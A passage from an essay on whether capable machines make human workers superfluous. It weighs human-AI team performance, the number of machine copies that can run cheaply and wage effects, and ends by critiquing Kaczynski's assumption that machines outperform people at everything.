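We can't infer much about whether people are needed from machines being "ahead" unless we know whom the machines are ahead of. Suppose a machine does a job better than 70 of a company's 100 employees. Based on the evidence of Vaccaro and her co-authors, the other 30 would probably improve its work, while many of the 70 would make it worse if they had the final say. The company would therefore get better results by keeping those 30, although the machine is ahead of the average worker.

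A machine that is ahead of all 100 people might still benefit from a human partner, as chess programs did. The claim that a machine is ahead of every team with tools is much stronger. If even teams that use the machine do no better than it does alone, people are no longer needed for the result.

The effect on pay depends on how many copies of a machine can run, as well as on how capable it is. If a machine were ahead of every human team but only a few copies could run, most people's jobs would be unaffected, because its owners would use it for the most valuable work. But a machine only as good as the average worker could push down wages for everyone whose work it can do, if it were cheap enough to run in the millions. People could therefore lose their livelihoods while the best human workers are still better than any machine.

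Kaczynski's assumption that machines do everything better than people is neither sufficient nor necessary for his conclusion. Even if machines were better at everything, people might find paid work as long as machine time was scarce, and the law might still require people. Most people could also be "superfluous" to the owners of cheap machines even if a few experts remained better than the machines.
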